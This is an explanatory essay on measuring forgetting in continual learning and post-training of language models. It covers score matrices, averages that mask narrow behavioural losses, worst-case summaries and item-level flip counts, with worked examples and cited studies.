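# Detecting the loss of narrow behaviours that average scores hide in continual learning

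## Further training, forgetting and the scores used to measure it

Continual learning is the training of a model on new data or tasks in sequence. Suppose a company runs a language model that looks up customer records, and trains it further on programming problems. The model's mean score on the company's test suite of a few dozen tasks rises from 71.2 to 71.7. Before the update, when a user asked for a record that did not exist, the model reliably answered that it was missing. Now it makes up a name, an address and an order number. Nobody at the company notices, because hardly any test items involve a missing record, and the gain in programming outweighs any drop in the score on those few items.

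The company is invented, but the situation is common. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text (pretraining). All later training is called post-training. It includes instruction tuning, which uses sample requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own outputs over others. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe post-training as a long pipeline in which each round can weaken what earlier rounds established, and they include the successive versions of a released model in that pipeline. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) also organises continual learning in language models by training stage. The problem also occurs outside chatbots. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studies maintenance models at Bosch, which had to learn 25 product configurations over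 five years while machines of the older configurations kept running.

Some systems also keep changing after release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, separate systems that adapt within one conversation, systems that write to a store that outlasts it, and systems whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) change in use. Changing the weights in use is still mostly a research topic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not alter its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave new version releases out of their definition because developers make those deliberately. In all of these cases, including new releases, finding losses requires comparing a later state of the system with an earlier one, called the baseline model.

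### Catastrophic forgetting

Early neural-network researchers knew that new training disturbs old knowledge. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen showed how badly it can do so when they taught a small network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, until it got all of them right, and then trained on the 17 sums that contain a two. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. People forget more gradually, as in an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood in which subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

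Forgetting happens because a network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Learning the ones means finding weights that give the right answers to those sums. Training on the twos then changes the weights, with no check that they still work for the ones, and French reports evidence that even a small change can be ruinous. The sharing cannot simply be removed, because it also lets a network generalise to inputs it has never seen.

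Even in this early work, whether a network counted as having forgotten something depended on how forgetting was measured. The first studies counted a pattern as forgotten when the network's output strayed too far from the learned answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long relearning took, and found that networks that had apparently forgotten everything could often recover it very quickly. It is therefore safest to define forgetting as an observed fall in performance on something the model did earlier, whatever the internal cause.

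### The score matrix

McCloskey and Cohen had two tasks and a test for each, so the loss was in plain sight. With twenty tasks researchers want a summary, and the standard summaries all come from one table. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on every task each time it finishes learning one. The entry R(i,j) is the score on task j after training stage i. A row shows the whole model at one moment, and a column follows one task through time. (There can be more rows than tasks, if one tests more often.)

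The matrix below is in per cent. Its task 1 column is an example from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018), and the other columns are made up to go with it.

| After stage | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | – | – | – | 70.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | – | – | 70.0 |
| 3 | 60 | 75 | 65 | – | 66.7 |
| 4 | 50 | 80 | 75 | 85 | 72.5 |

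**Average accuracy** is the mean of the last row. With T tasks:

average accuracy = [R(T,1) + R(T,2) + … + R(T,T)] / T = (50 + 80 + 75 + 85) / 4 = 72.5

**Backward transfer** is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take each task except the last, subtract the score it had right after its own stage from its final score, and average the differences:

backward transfer = mean over j < T of [R(T,j) − R(j,j)] = (−20 + 20 + 10) / 3 = +3.3

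**Average forgetting**, which Chaudhry and colleagues introduced, starts from the best score the task ever had before the last stage. Here a positive number is bad news:

average forgetting = mean over j < T of [max over i < T of R(i,j) − R(T,j)] = (30 − 5 − 10) / 3 = 5.0

Average accuracy ends at its highest value of the run. Backward transfer is positive, which suggests that later training helped the earlier tasks on balance, but average forgetting is also positive, which suggests that it hurt them. The two measures disagree because they start from different points, and backward transfer leaves out task 1's rise to 80 after stage 2, before it fell. Chaudhry and colleagues objected to backward transfer for this reason. In their example, it shows a loss of 20 points on task 1, although the drop from the peak is 30.

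The best earlier score is the better reference for detecting losses, but it can exaggerate them. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually a lucky one, so with few test items the measure will show some forgetting where there was none. Averaging forgetting across tasks can also hide losses. Tasks that improved count as negative forgetting and cancel part of the loss, which is why a 30-point drop on task 1 comes out as an average of 5 and is visible only in the column for task 1.

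Two methods can have almost the same average accuracy even when one has forgotten much more than the other. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested several methods on twenty tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, separate small networks, one for each task, reached an average accuracy of 0.56. A single larger network trained with elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to weights on which earlier tasks depend, reached 0.55. Backward transfer was zero for the separate networks and −0.19 for the single one. The single network had learned the earlier tasks better than the separate networks had, but then lost an average of 19 points of accuracy on them. Chaudhry and colleagues call a failure to learn the new task intransigence, and they measure it separately from forgetting, by comparison with a model trained on all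 the data at once.

These formulas come from experiments in which a network starts out knowing nothing, so they need two changes for language models. A language model can already do a great deal before post-training, and the first stage may destroy some of that ability. The matrix therefore needs a row 0 for the baseline model, and the search for the best earlier score has to include that row. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (Michel, Chierchia and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of average forgetting in which the search begins only at the task's own stage, so it would miss this kind of loss.

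The test must also stay the same. Michel and colleagues show this with a classifier that guesses at random. It faces five tasks of two classes each, and at every stage it has to choose among all classes introduced so far. Its accuracy on task 1 falls from 50%, when there are two classes, to 10%, when there are ten. By the formula, it has forgotten 40 points of task 1 and its average forgetting is 16 points, although it never learned anything and its accuracy fell only because the test became harder. Something similar happens to a language model if the tester changes the prompt format or the grading rule between two versions.

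### Averages over items and averages over tasks

"The average score" can mean two different numbers. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato first average over the test items within each task and then average the tasks, so that each task has the same weight. One can also pool all the items and compute the share of correct answers. Each task then counts in proportion to its number of items:

item average = [n(1)·R(T,1) + … + n(T)·R(T,T)] / [n(1) + … + n(T)]

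where n(j) is the number of test items for task j. Suppose the four tasks in the matrix have 100, 1,000, 400 and 500 items. The task average of the last row is still 72.5, but the item average is 78.8. Task 1, the one that got worse, carries a quarter of the weight in the first number and a twentieth in the second.

The average over items and the average over tasks are equal when all the test sets are the same size, as they often are in image benchmarks. Suites for language models tend to combine tests of very different sizes, so a report on them should state which average it uses. The task average shows losses on small tasks more clearly, but it can still hide losses on a small group of items inside a large task, because each task's score is itself an average over items. If 20 of the 1,000 items for task 2 concern missing records, they make up 2% of that task's score under either method.

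### Behaviours, capabilities and propensities

The model described at the start lost a narrow behaviour, which is smaller than a task. A behaviour is a describable regularity in what a model does on a stated class of inputs. It is narrow if it concerns a small share of all inputs, and so a small share of an ordinary test suite. To measure a narrow behaviour, the tester needs a probe, which is a set of test items with a scoring rule that measures only that behaviour and a result that is reported separately.

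It also helps to know whether a probe measures a capability or a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes the usual distinction, in which a capability is what a system can do and a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate it with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system can find the best allocation, and does so when age and gender play no part. When they do play a part, they distort its choices, a fault that a test of planning skill would miss.

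The two also behave differently as quantities, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put this into a formula. More of a capability is always better. In the standard model from psychological testing, the chance of success on an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. With a propensity one can have too much as well as too little. Their model therefore multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

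P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Success is likely when the tendency θ lies between the limits b₁ and b₂, and the factor A scales the peak to 1. One of their items offers 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, or a 1% chance of 500 dollars, with expected values of 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A system that takes too much risk chooses the 500-dollar option and one that takes too little chooses the certain 10 dollars, and both choices have a lower expected value than the 30-dollar option.

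One of the four propensities they test is the tendency to make claims about things one does not know, with prudence at the other end of the scale. The invented customer record is an example of this tendency. The formula implies that the probe must also include records that exist, because a model that calls every record missing would be useless but would get full marks on a probe made only of missing records. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also keep their items easy on purpose, so that a wrong answer reflects the tendency and not a lack of skill. A probe for missing records should likewise use lookups that the baseline model performs without trouble. Even then, a failure would not show whether the updated model can no longer tell that a record is missing, or can tell and answers anyway.

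### Why a task is the wrong unit

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, define a task by its training samples and the distribution they come from. A behaviour is defined by inputs and outputs, regardless of where it came from. Sometimes a task and a behaviour coincide. For McCloskey and Cohen's network, "the sums with a one" was both a training set and a class of inputs with a regular response, so the task's score also measured the behaviour.

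The missing record is a harder case. A model can meet the same situation when a customer database lacks a record, a contract lacks the clause a user asks about, or a programming library lacks the function a user wants to call. These belong to separate tasks, so the behaviour is spread across several columns of the matrix and has none of its own. It is also debatable whether this is one behaviour or three. If the update destroys only the database case, a probe that pools all three will show a moderate drop instead of a complete loss. The tester therefore has to specify exactly which inputs the probe covers, and when in doubt it is better to report the cases separately.

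Within a single task, some behaviours can also improve while others get worse. Suppose a model's news summaries are graded with one quality score, and after an update the model writes smoother sentences but no longer copies figures exactly from the source. The score may not change, because the graders like the prose and do not check every number.

A model can also pick up behaviours that nobody set out to teach. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model whose developer rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality, after which the model brought up goblins more often. This was drift, a systematic change relative to the baseline model, whether harmful or not. A matrix of accuracies can't record this change, because there was no goblin task and no right answer to score. A probe could still detect it by counting how many replies to ordinary requests mention goblins before and after the update.

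## How an average can stay level while one component collapses

Every mean over test results is a weighted sum of its components, so its change is a weighted sum of their changes:

change in the mean = w(1)·Δ(1) + w(2)·Δ(2) + … + w(k)·Δ(k)

Here Δ(j) is the change in component j, and the weights w(j) add up to 1. A component can be a task, a probe, or a group of items inside a task. If a component with weight w falls by d points and the others do not move, the mean falls by only w × d points, an effect called dilution.

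Suppose the company with the customer records tests its model on 20,000 items, and 200 of them ask for records that do not exist. The baseline model passes 190 of the 200 (95%) and the updated model passes 10 (5%). These items have a weight of 1%, so a fall of 90 points takes 0.9 points off the mean. The other 19,800 items cancel the loss if their pass rate rises by

w × d / (1 − w) = 0.01 × 90 / 0.99 = 0.91 points

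which is 180 items. The updated model then passes 180 more items of other kinds and 180 fewer missing-record items, and the mean is exactly where it was.

No pass rate can fall by more than 100 points, so a component with weight w can lower the mean by at most 100w points. A developer who investigates only drops of at least one point will miss the complete loss of any component that weighs less than 1%, even if nothing else in the suite changes. Adding tests on other subjects makes the loss harder to detect. If the company adds another 20,000 items, the same collapse lowers the mean by 0.45 points instead of 0.9.

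Dilution also happens over time. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that leave the model's weights fixed and write notes to an external memory after each task. A common score for these systems is cumulative accuracy, the share of all tasks so far that the system solved. Suppose a system solves a steady 80% of its first 900 tasks and then none of the next 100. Its cumulative accuracy is still 72%. Dong and colleagues therefore also measure how far cumulative accuracy drops from its peak (8 percentage points here) and retest earlier tasks with the later memory. They found that many memory methods made strong gains in accuracy but also showed significant forgetting.

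### Opposite movements

Dilution alone still leaves a small drop in the mean, but a gain in another component can cancel it. The same training can cause both the gain and the loss. Developers train a model further to raise some score, and usually succeed, but that training can also lower another score.

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics. Between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 56.5% to 62.4%, while its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell 7.1 points, from 52.3% to 45.2%. The mean of the two fell only 0.6 points, from 54.4% to 53.8%, because the gain in mathematics offset most of the loss in science.

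Releasing an update only when the mean score has not fallen makes cancellation more common among the models that users get. The rule blocks updates in which a collapse lowers the mean, so any released update that contains a collapse must also contain gains large enough to offset it.

### Averages of averages

The scores in a results table are usually averages themselves, and each further layer of averaging dilutes a loss again. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three small language models on new facts from each of two subject areas, giving six settings, and tested each model on five benchmarks. One benchmark, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the paper used five questions from each subject. Suppose that in one setting, a model that answered all five questions in one subject correctly now gets all five wrong, and its other answers stay the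 same. Its MMLU score falls by 1.75 points, its mean over the five benchmarks by 0.35, and the mean over the six settings by 0.06.

Shi and colleagues compared InstructReplay, a form of replay in which the model keeps training on its own earlier answers to general instructions, with a variant that replays the answers that came with the instruction dataset. The variant lowered MMLU by an average of 5.3 points over six settings. It lowered MMLU by 18.2 and 12.3 points in the two settings with the model SmolLM3, while the average change in the four settings with the other two models was close to zero. The overall average doesn't show that nearly all of the loss came from one model.

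The average score on a single benchmark can also hide uneven losses. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average pass rate fell by 45 points, but the drop was only 11 points on length instructions and at least 55 points on instructions about structure or specific content.

### Scores that count only declines

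One remedy for cancellation is to ignore gains. Khan, Liu and colleagues define a forgetting score over a set of retention benchmarks, none of which they used in training:

forgetting score = mean over benchmarks of min(Δ, 0)

A benchmark that improved counts as zero, so the score is never positive, and a more negative score means more forgetting. Shi and colleagues use the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it F. They also define W, the largest single decline:

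F = mean over benchmarks of max(0, baseline score − new score)

W = largest value of (baseline score − new score)

The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B in *TMS* show how these measures differ. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model lost 24.6 points on ARC-Challenge, 23.7 on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several documents) and 3.7 on SafetyBench (multiple-choice questions on safety). Over these three benchmarks, the forgetting score is −17.3 and the largest decline is 24.6. After GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the changes were −0.2, −1.1 and +1.3. The plain mean of these changes is zero, but the forgetting score is −0.4 because it counts the two small losses and ignores the gain on SafetyBench.

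The retention suite of Khan, Liu and colleagues also includes two tests of resistance to harmful requests, scored by the share of attacks that succeed. A higher share is worse, so its sign has to be reversed before applying the formula. Otherwise, the formula will treat a rise in successful attacks as an improvement and count it as zero.

Ignoring gains stops them from cancelling losses, but averaging can still dilute a large loss on one benchmark. F is 4 whether one of five benchmarks falls by 20 points or all five fall by 4, while W is 20 in the first case and 4 in the second. F also depends on how many of the benchmarks can register the damage. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 35 points on the four benchmarks that require a written answer but hardly changed the score on MMLU, which they measured by comparing the probabilities of the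 answer options. F was 28. Adding five more benchmarks that reacted like MMLU would have halved it to about 14 for the same models.

Like average forgetting, F can exaggerate a loss. F does so because it counts falls that happen by chance but leaves out rises. For InstructReplay, F averaged 2.4 over the six settings, but the plain average loss over the same benchmarks was about 1.2.

W is the only one of these summaries in which gains and unaffected benchmarks don't make a loss look smaller. When SmolLM3 learned facts from biomedical articles by ordinary fine-tuning, F was 43, but accuracy on IFEval fell from 71% to 9%, so W was at least 62. W is still computed from whole-benchmark scores, though, so if a behaviour makes up 2% of one benchmark's items, losing it completely adds at most 2 points to W.

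### The Québec French study

The clearest demonstration of masking comes from a study of dialect. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) further trained nine language models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on text from Québec and measured what the models gained and lost. Each training run used 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of plain text, so that differences between runs would reflect the kind of text rather than its amount. The text came from nine sources, some formal (literature, Wikipedia articles and news) and some informal (web forums, social media and transcribed speech). Training adjusted only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged.

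The main test of Québec French, QFrCoRE, contains 4,633 regional expressions, and the model must pick the right meaning of each from ten options. A matching test covers 4,938 expressions from standard French. The researchers checked for forgetting with four more tests in standard French: AlloCiné (20,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative), MMS (63,190 short texts to classify by sentiment), PAWS-X (2,000 sentence pairs to judge for whether they mean the same thing) and Fr-BoolQ (178 yes/no questions about a passage). They report these four only for CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.35 billion weights, which they chose for closer study because its score on Québec expressions had risen the most.

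In the replay experiment, CroissantLLM was trained on an even mix of formal and informal Québec text, with 10%, 25% or 50% of it replaced by standard French. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over three training runs. Macro-F1 is calculated by giving each possible answer a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, then averaging those scores.

| Training | AlloCiné | PAWS-X | Fr-BoolQ | MMS | Mean |
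|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline model) | 50.4 | 35.5 | 56.2 | 25.4 | 41.9 |
| Mixed text, no replay | 50.8 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.3 | 39.0 |
| 10% replay | 47.7 | 36.2 | 45.8 | 25.4 | 38.8 |
| 25% replay | 45.4 | 36.0 | 48.1 | 25.4 | 38.7 |
| 50% replay | 43.1 | 35.7 | 50.1 | 25.4 | 38.6 |
| Formal text only | 56.6 | 41.0 | 37.7 | 25.5 | 40.2 |
| Mixed text, 60 million tokens | 61.8 | 39.0 | 43.5 | 25.4 | 42.4 |

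The mean stays near 38.8 at every replay ratio, about 3 points below the baseline model, because gains and losses on individual tasks largely offset each other. Between no replay and 50% replay, Fr-BoolQ rose by 9.3 points as replay restored much of the reading comprehension that the Québec text had damaged. Over the same range, AlloCiné fell by 7.7 points because replay damaged the classification of film reviews, which had been fine. The researchers describe PAWS-X as static, but it fell by 3.3 points, and without that fall the mean would have risen slightly. The score on Québec expressions hardly moved.

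Training on formal text alone raised the score on Québec expressions from 27.5 to 35.7, as intended. The mean of the four standard French tests fell by only 1.7 points, which hid an 18.5-point drop on Fr-BoolQ. After training on 60 million tokens of mixed text, the mean was half a point above the baseline model's, but Fr-BoolQ was still down by 12.7 points.

Weighting the mean by number of items would have hidden the loss almost completely. Fr-BoolQ has 178 of the 85,368 items in the four tests (0.2%), so its 18.5-point fall would have lowered the mean by 0.04 points.

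In the larger models, gains and losses cancelled in a different way. After training on informal text only, eight of the nine models got worse on Québec expressions, and all nine got better on standard French ones. Averaged across the nine models, the Québec score changed by −4.0 and the standard French score by +5.0. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the changes were −7.8 and +6.5. A developer with a single score for "French expressions" would have seen a small average improvement, even though the training made most of the models worse at the Québec expressions it was meant to teach.

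Researchers who have no dialect test often use perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, so lower is better, and it is also built on an average. If p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N tokens, then

perplexity = exp( −[log p(1) + … + log p(N)] / N )

A regional expression contributes a few tokens among thousands of ordinary ones, so it has little effect on average perplexity. When Khan, Khoury and Kosseim left literature out of the training mix, perplexity on Québec text improved from 15.91 to 10.46, CroissantLLM's best value in the study. The score on Québec expressions fell from 33.7 to 28.3, barely above the baseline model's 27.5. The researchers explain that literary text has a dense vocabulary, and that removing it makes the text easier to predict. If they also removed it from the held-out text, as this explanation suggests,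 the two perplexities come from different tests and are not comparable. In the replay experiment, perplexity on standard French improved at every step even though performance on AlloCiné declined.

The test has only 178 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of nearly 4 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the 18.5-point loss. The 9.3-point recovery is less certain, although the score rose at each of the three steps. All the results on the four retention tests come from one small model with one training configuration, and the study did not examine the text the models write.

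It is also unclear what the model lost. On a yes/no test with equal numbers of each answer, a model that always answers yes gets a macro-F1 of 33, and it gets about 38 if yes is right 60% of the time. The Fr-BoolQ score of 37.7 may therefore mean that the model had started giving nearly every question the same answer, rather than become worse at reading. PAWS-X was already at 35.5 before any training, so its score had little room to fall. Whatever the cause, the mean did not show the drop in Fr-BoolQ.

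### The case for averages

The best defence of averages starts from use. Let p(j) be the share of users' requests that belong to class j, and s(j) the chance that the model handles such a request well. Then

p(1)·s(1) + p(2)·s(2) + … + p(k)·s(k)

is the chance that the model handles a randomly chosen request well. A developer who must choose between two versions has good reason to want this number. It is also steadier than its parts. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so at the same pass rate a score on 200 items is ten times as noisy as a score on 20,000. A developer who reacts to every dip in every component will spend a lot of time chasing noise, and one who refuses any loss at all may never release anything.

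Averages often work for comparing training methods. Shi and colleagues ranked InstructReplay against seven other methods in six settings, using one score that ignored gains and another that let gains offset losses. InstructReplay came first in every setting under both scores.

The defence assumes that a success of one kind makes up for a failure of another. This is roughly true of two sets of programming exercises but not of the customer records, because a user whose program fails to run knows that it has failed, while a user who receives an invented order number may act on it. If an invented record does as much harm as 20 failed programs, then 180 lost answers outweigh 180 gained ones by 20 to 1. Weighting the scores by harm makes the mean a sensible measure again, but someone has to estimate the harm, and an ordinary benchmark mean treats every failure as equally harmful. The gains and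 losses may also fall on different people. In the Québec study, informal text made the models better for readers of standard French and worse for the people whose dialect it was supposed to serve.

The weights would also have to match how people use the model, but in most suites they reflect which tests happened to exist. Two of the four retention tests in the Québec study measure sentiment, so sentiment gets half the weight in the mean. Weighting by the number of test items would give MMS alone 74%. Neither weight is based on how often people ask a model about sentiment. A developer with usage records can choose better weights, but those records describe past use, and an update that improves programming may attract more programmers.

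Suppose the weights do match use, and one request in a thousand concerns a missing record. A fall from 95% to 5% on those requests then lowers the average by 0.09 points. That figure is correct for the average request, but it reflects the harm only if harm grows in proportion to frequency. A service with a million requests a day would give out 900 more invented records daily. Some failures, such as deleting a database or leaking a password, can do serious damage even if they happen once. Past frequency is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker who finds a weakness will use it as often as possible. The average may also overstate the harm from a frequent fault, because people notice it and learn to work around it.

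A usage-weighted mean is a reasonable way to choose between versions when the components are about equally important and no behaviour in the suite is both rare and seriously harmful to lose. But an unchanged mean is poor evidence that nothing was lost, because a model that lost one behaviour and improved slightly at everything else can have the same mean as a model that did not change.

### The mean, the worst case and a limit for each component

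Three other summaries focus on the worst results. The minimum is the score of the worst component. The mean of the worst fraction is the average score of, for example, the worst fifth of components. With per-component limits, evaluators decide in advance how far each component's score may fall and list those that fell further.

All three should use changes from the baseline model rather than final scores. If one hard probe has always scored 30% and another falls from 80% to 35%, the minimum final score stays at 30% and does not show the drop.

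The table applies the summaries to four invented updates, each with ten equally weighted components and a limit of 10 points per component.

| Changes in the ten components | Mean | Worst | Mean of worst two | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One falls by 45, nine rise by 5 | 0 | −45 | −20 | 1 |
| Two fall by 20, eight rise by 5 | 0 | −20 | −20 | 2 |
| All ten fall by 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
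| One falls by 12 through chance, nine stay level | −1.2 | −12 | −6 | 1 |

The mean does not reveal either update with heavy losses, but it gives the clearest signal when everything gets slightly worse and no component reaches the limit. The minimum reveals the collapse in the top row but does not show that the next update damaged two components. Averaging the worst two makes those updates look identical, because in the top row it combines a collapse with a gain. This average is less sensitive than the minimum to a single unlucky result, but like the mean, it dilutes the loss when it includes components that were not damaged.

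The bottom row shows the drawback of looking at the worst case. Nothing has really changed, but both the minimum and the limit raise an alarm, because with many small probes, at least one will nearly always score low by chance.

Limits have an advantage over the other summaries because they can differ between components. The company could allow a fall of 5 points on programming style but only 2 on missing records, because an invented record does more harm. This makes the judgement about harm explicit, and a gain in programming cannot offset a loss in record lookups. The mean is still worth reporting alongside the limits, since it is the only one of the four summaries that clearly distinguishes a slight decline in every component from no decline.

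## Counting the individual items lost and gained

A tester who keeps the result of every test item, and not only the total, can see losses that the total hides. Suppose the baseline model and the updated model both take the same 1,000-item test:

| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 620 | 80 (lost) | 700 |
| Wrong before | 85 (gained) | 215 | 300 |
| Total | 705 | 295 | 1,000 |

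A lost item is one that the model passed before the training step and failed after it, and a gained item is the reverse. Items with the same result both times have no effect on the change in accuracy, so

change in accuracy = share gained − share lost = 8.5 − 8.0 = +0.5 points

A half-point rise on a 1,000-item test could come from 5 gained items and no lost ones, or from 300 gained and 295 lost. If accuracy is a before the update and b after it, the share of items lost is at least a − b (or zero, if accuracy rose) and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b. Unchanged accuracy rules out large losses only when accuracy is very high or very low. If accuracy is 98% before and after, at most 2% of the items can be lost, but if it is 70%, up to 30% can be.

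### Negative flips in image models

Engineers ran into this problem with image classifiers before language models were common. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) called lost items negative flips and measured them as a share of all test images. They compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the images one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one network with the other would therefore lose about 5.2% of the images and gain as many.

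In another experiment, they trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, twice on the same data. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, and the second network lost 6.44% of the images. If the networks' errors had been independent, the lost share would have been the first network's accuracy times the second's error rate, or 21%. The networks mostly failed on the same images, but the second still misclassified about one in eleven of the images the first got right. The training data had not changed, so a lost item alone is not evidence that new data overwrote old knowledge.

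Much of this turnover was avoidable. Yan and colleagues added a training objective that keeps the new network's outputs close to the old one's, especially on images that the old network classified correctly. The lost share fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose by only 0.2 points. *ELODI* (2022), which develops another method for this purpose, cites lost shares of 4% to 5% between image models with identical error rates, in a field where a one-point improvement counts as significant. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), losses are most likely when an update adds new classes. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the lost share was likewise higher when the new network had to learn twice as many classes (8.1%) than when it had twice as many training images per class (4.0%).

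### Facts are not interchangeable

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) applied item counts to the post-training of language models in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They argue that averaging makes sense when test items are interchangeable samples of one skill, such as pictures of cats, but not when each item tests a separate piece of knowledge. A model that forgets one American president does not make up for it by recalling another, and remembering a rule of the programming library NumPy does not help a user who needs the syntax of a particular cloud service.

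Their two measures are the lost and gained shares of N items:

F (forgetting) = number of lost items / N

BT (backward transfer) = number of gained items / N

BT counts only gains, unlike the backward transfer of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, which is a net change and can be negative. The net change here is BT − F.

The argument is most convincing for facts. Harmon and colleagues apply the same count to logic puzzles and mathematics, where a lost item may reflect unreliability rather than missing knowledge. If a model solves one long division problem and fails another, and an update reverses the results, the model has probably not lost anything a user would miss.

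### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can answer correctly by luck, get the same question wrong after the update, and so seem to have forgotten something it never knew. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens from accuracy alone. They assume that the model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. One random pick in k is right, so there is one lucky answer for every k − 1 wrong ones. At accuracy a,

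share correct by luck = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

A false loss needs a lucky answer before the update and a wrong one after it. Treating the two as independent gives

chance term = [(1 − a(before)) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a(after))

Harmon and colleagues subtract this chance term from F and set negative results to zero. They subtract the same term from BT, so the correction changes the difference between gains and losses only when a negative result is set to zero.

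If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no items are gained, F is 10%. The share correct by luck before the update is 0.20 / 3 = 6.7%, so the chance term is 0.067 × 0.30 = 2% and the corrected loss is 8%. Harmon and colleagues gave about 6% for this example in their October 2025 preprint and again in the 2026 conference version. Their own formula gives 8%, so the mistake is in the example rather than the method.

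Language models fit the assumption of random guessing poorly. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes much of their sensitivity to option order to a built-in preference for certain option letters. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoid option D. Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

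The assumption that the two models guess independently is just as doubtful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture. An updated model starts from the baseline model, so its guesses are probably even more similar to the baseline's.

How much this matters depends on how the model answers questions it has not learned. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions, and the update does not change which ones. The correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, so the model gets 100 of the other 400 right by luck, and its accuracy is 70% before and after the update.

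| What the model does on the 400 questions | Lost | Chance term | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A before and after | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Guesses at random, afresh each time | 7.5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Picks A before, C after | 10% | 3% | 7% |

The model has forgotten nothing in any row, but the corrected loss ranges from zero to 7%. The middle row is surprising because the model does guess at random there. The formula multiplies the lucky answers by the overall error rate after the update, which is 30%. But the model mostly still has to guess on the same questions as before, and its error rate on those is 75%. For an unchanged model that guesses afresh, the true share of false losses is (1 − a) / k, or 7.5% here.

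The correction can also remove real losses. Suppose the model that always picks A forgets 40 answers and learns 40 others. It still gets a quarter of the forgotten ones right, because their answer is A, so 30 items count as lost and 30 as gained. Both shares are 3%, and the correction reduces both to zero.

### Flips between two runs of the same model

Guessing is not the only source of false losses. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and most systems then draw the token at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore solve a problem today and fail it tomorrow. If p(i) is the chance that it answers item i correctly, the expected lost share between two runs is

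mean over items of p(i) × (1 − p(i))

and the expected gained share is the same. Suppose a model always solves 500 of 1,000 items, never solves 200, and solves each of the other 300 with probability 0.7. Its expected accuracy is 71% in every run, but from one run to the next it loses 63 items on average and gains 63 others. Items that the model always or never solves contribute nothing.

*When Elo Lies* (2026) shows how large the effect can be on hard problems. Models attempted the same programming contests several times and were scored with the rating system that the contest site uses for people. One model, MiniMax-M2, had an average rating of 1,832 in its first run and 1,483 in its third, because it solved different problems each time.

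Testers can reduce these flips with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but they can't eliminate them. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models with greedy decoding on 6,596 wordings of 902 school mathematics problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, about equally in both directions, because the software that runs the models does not repeat its calculations exactly. Small changes in the prompt have a larger effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning. Accuracy usually changed little, but in the worst cases models answered more than 23% of questions correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

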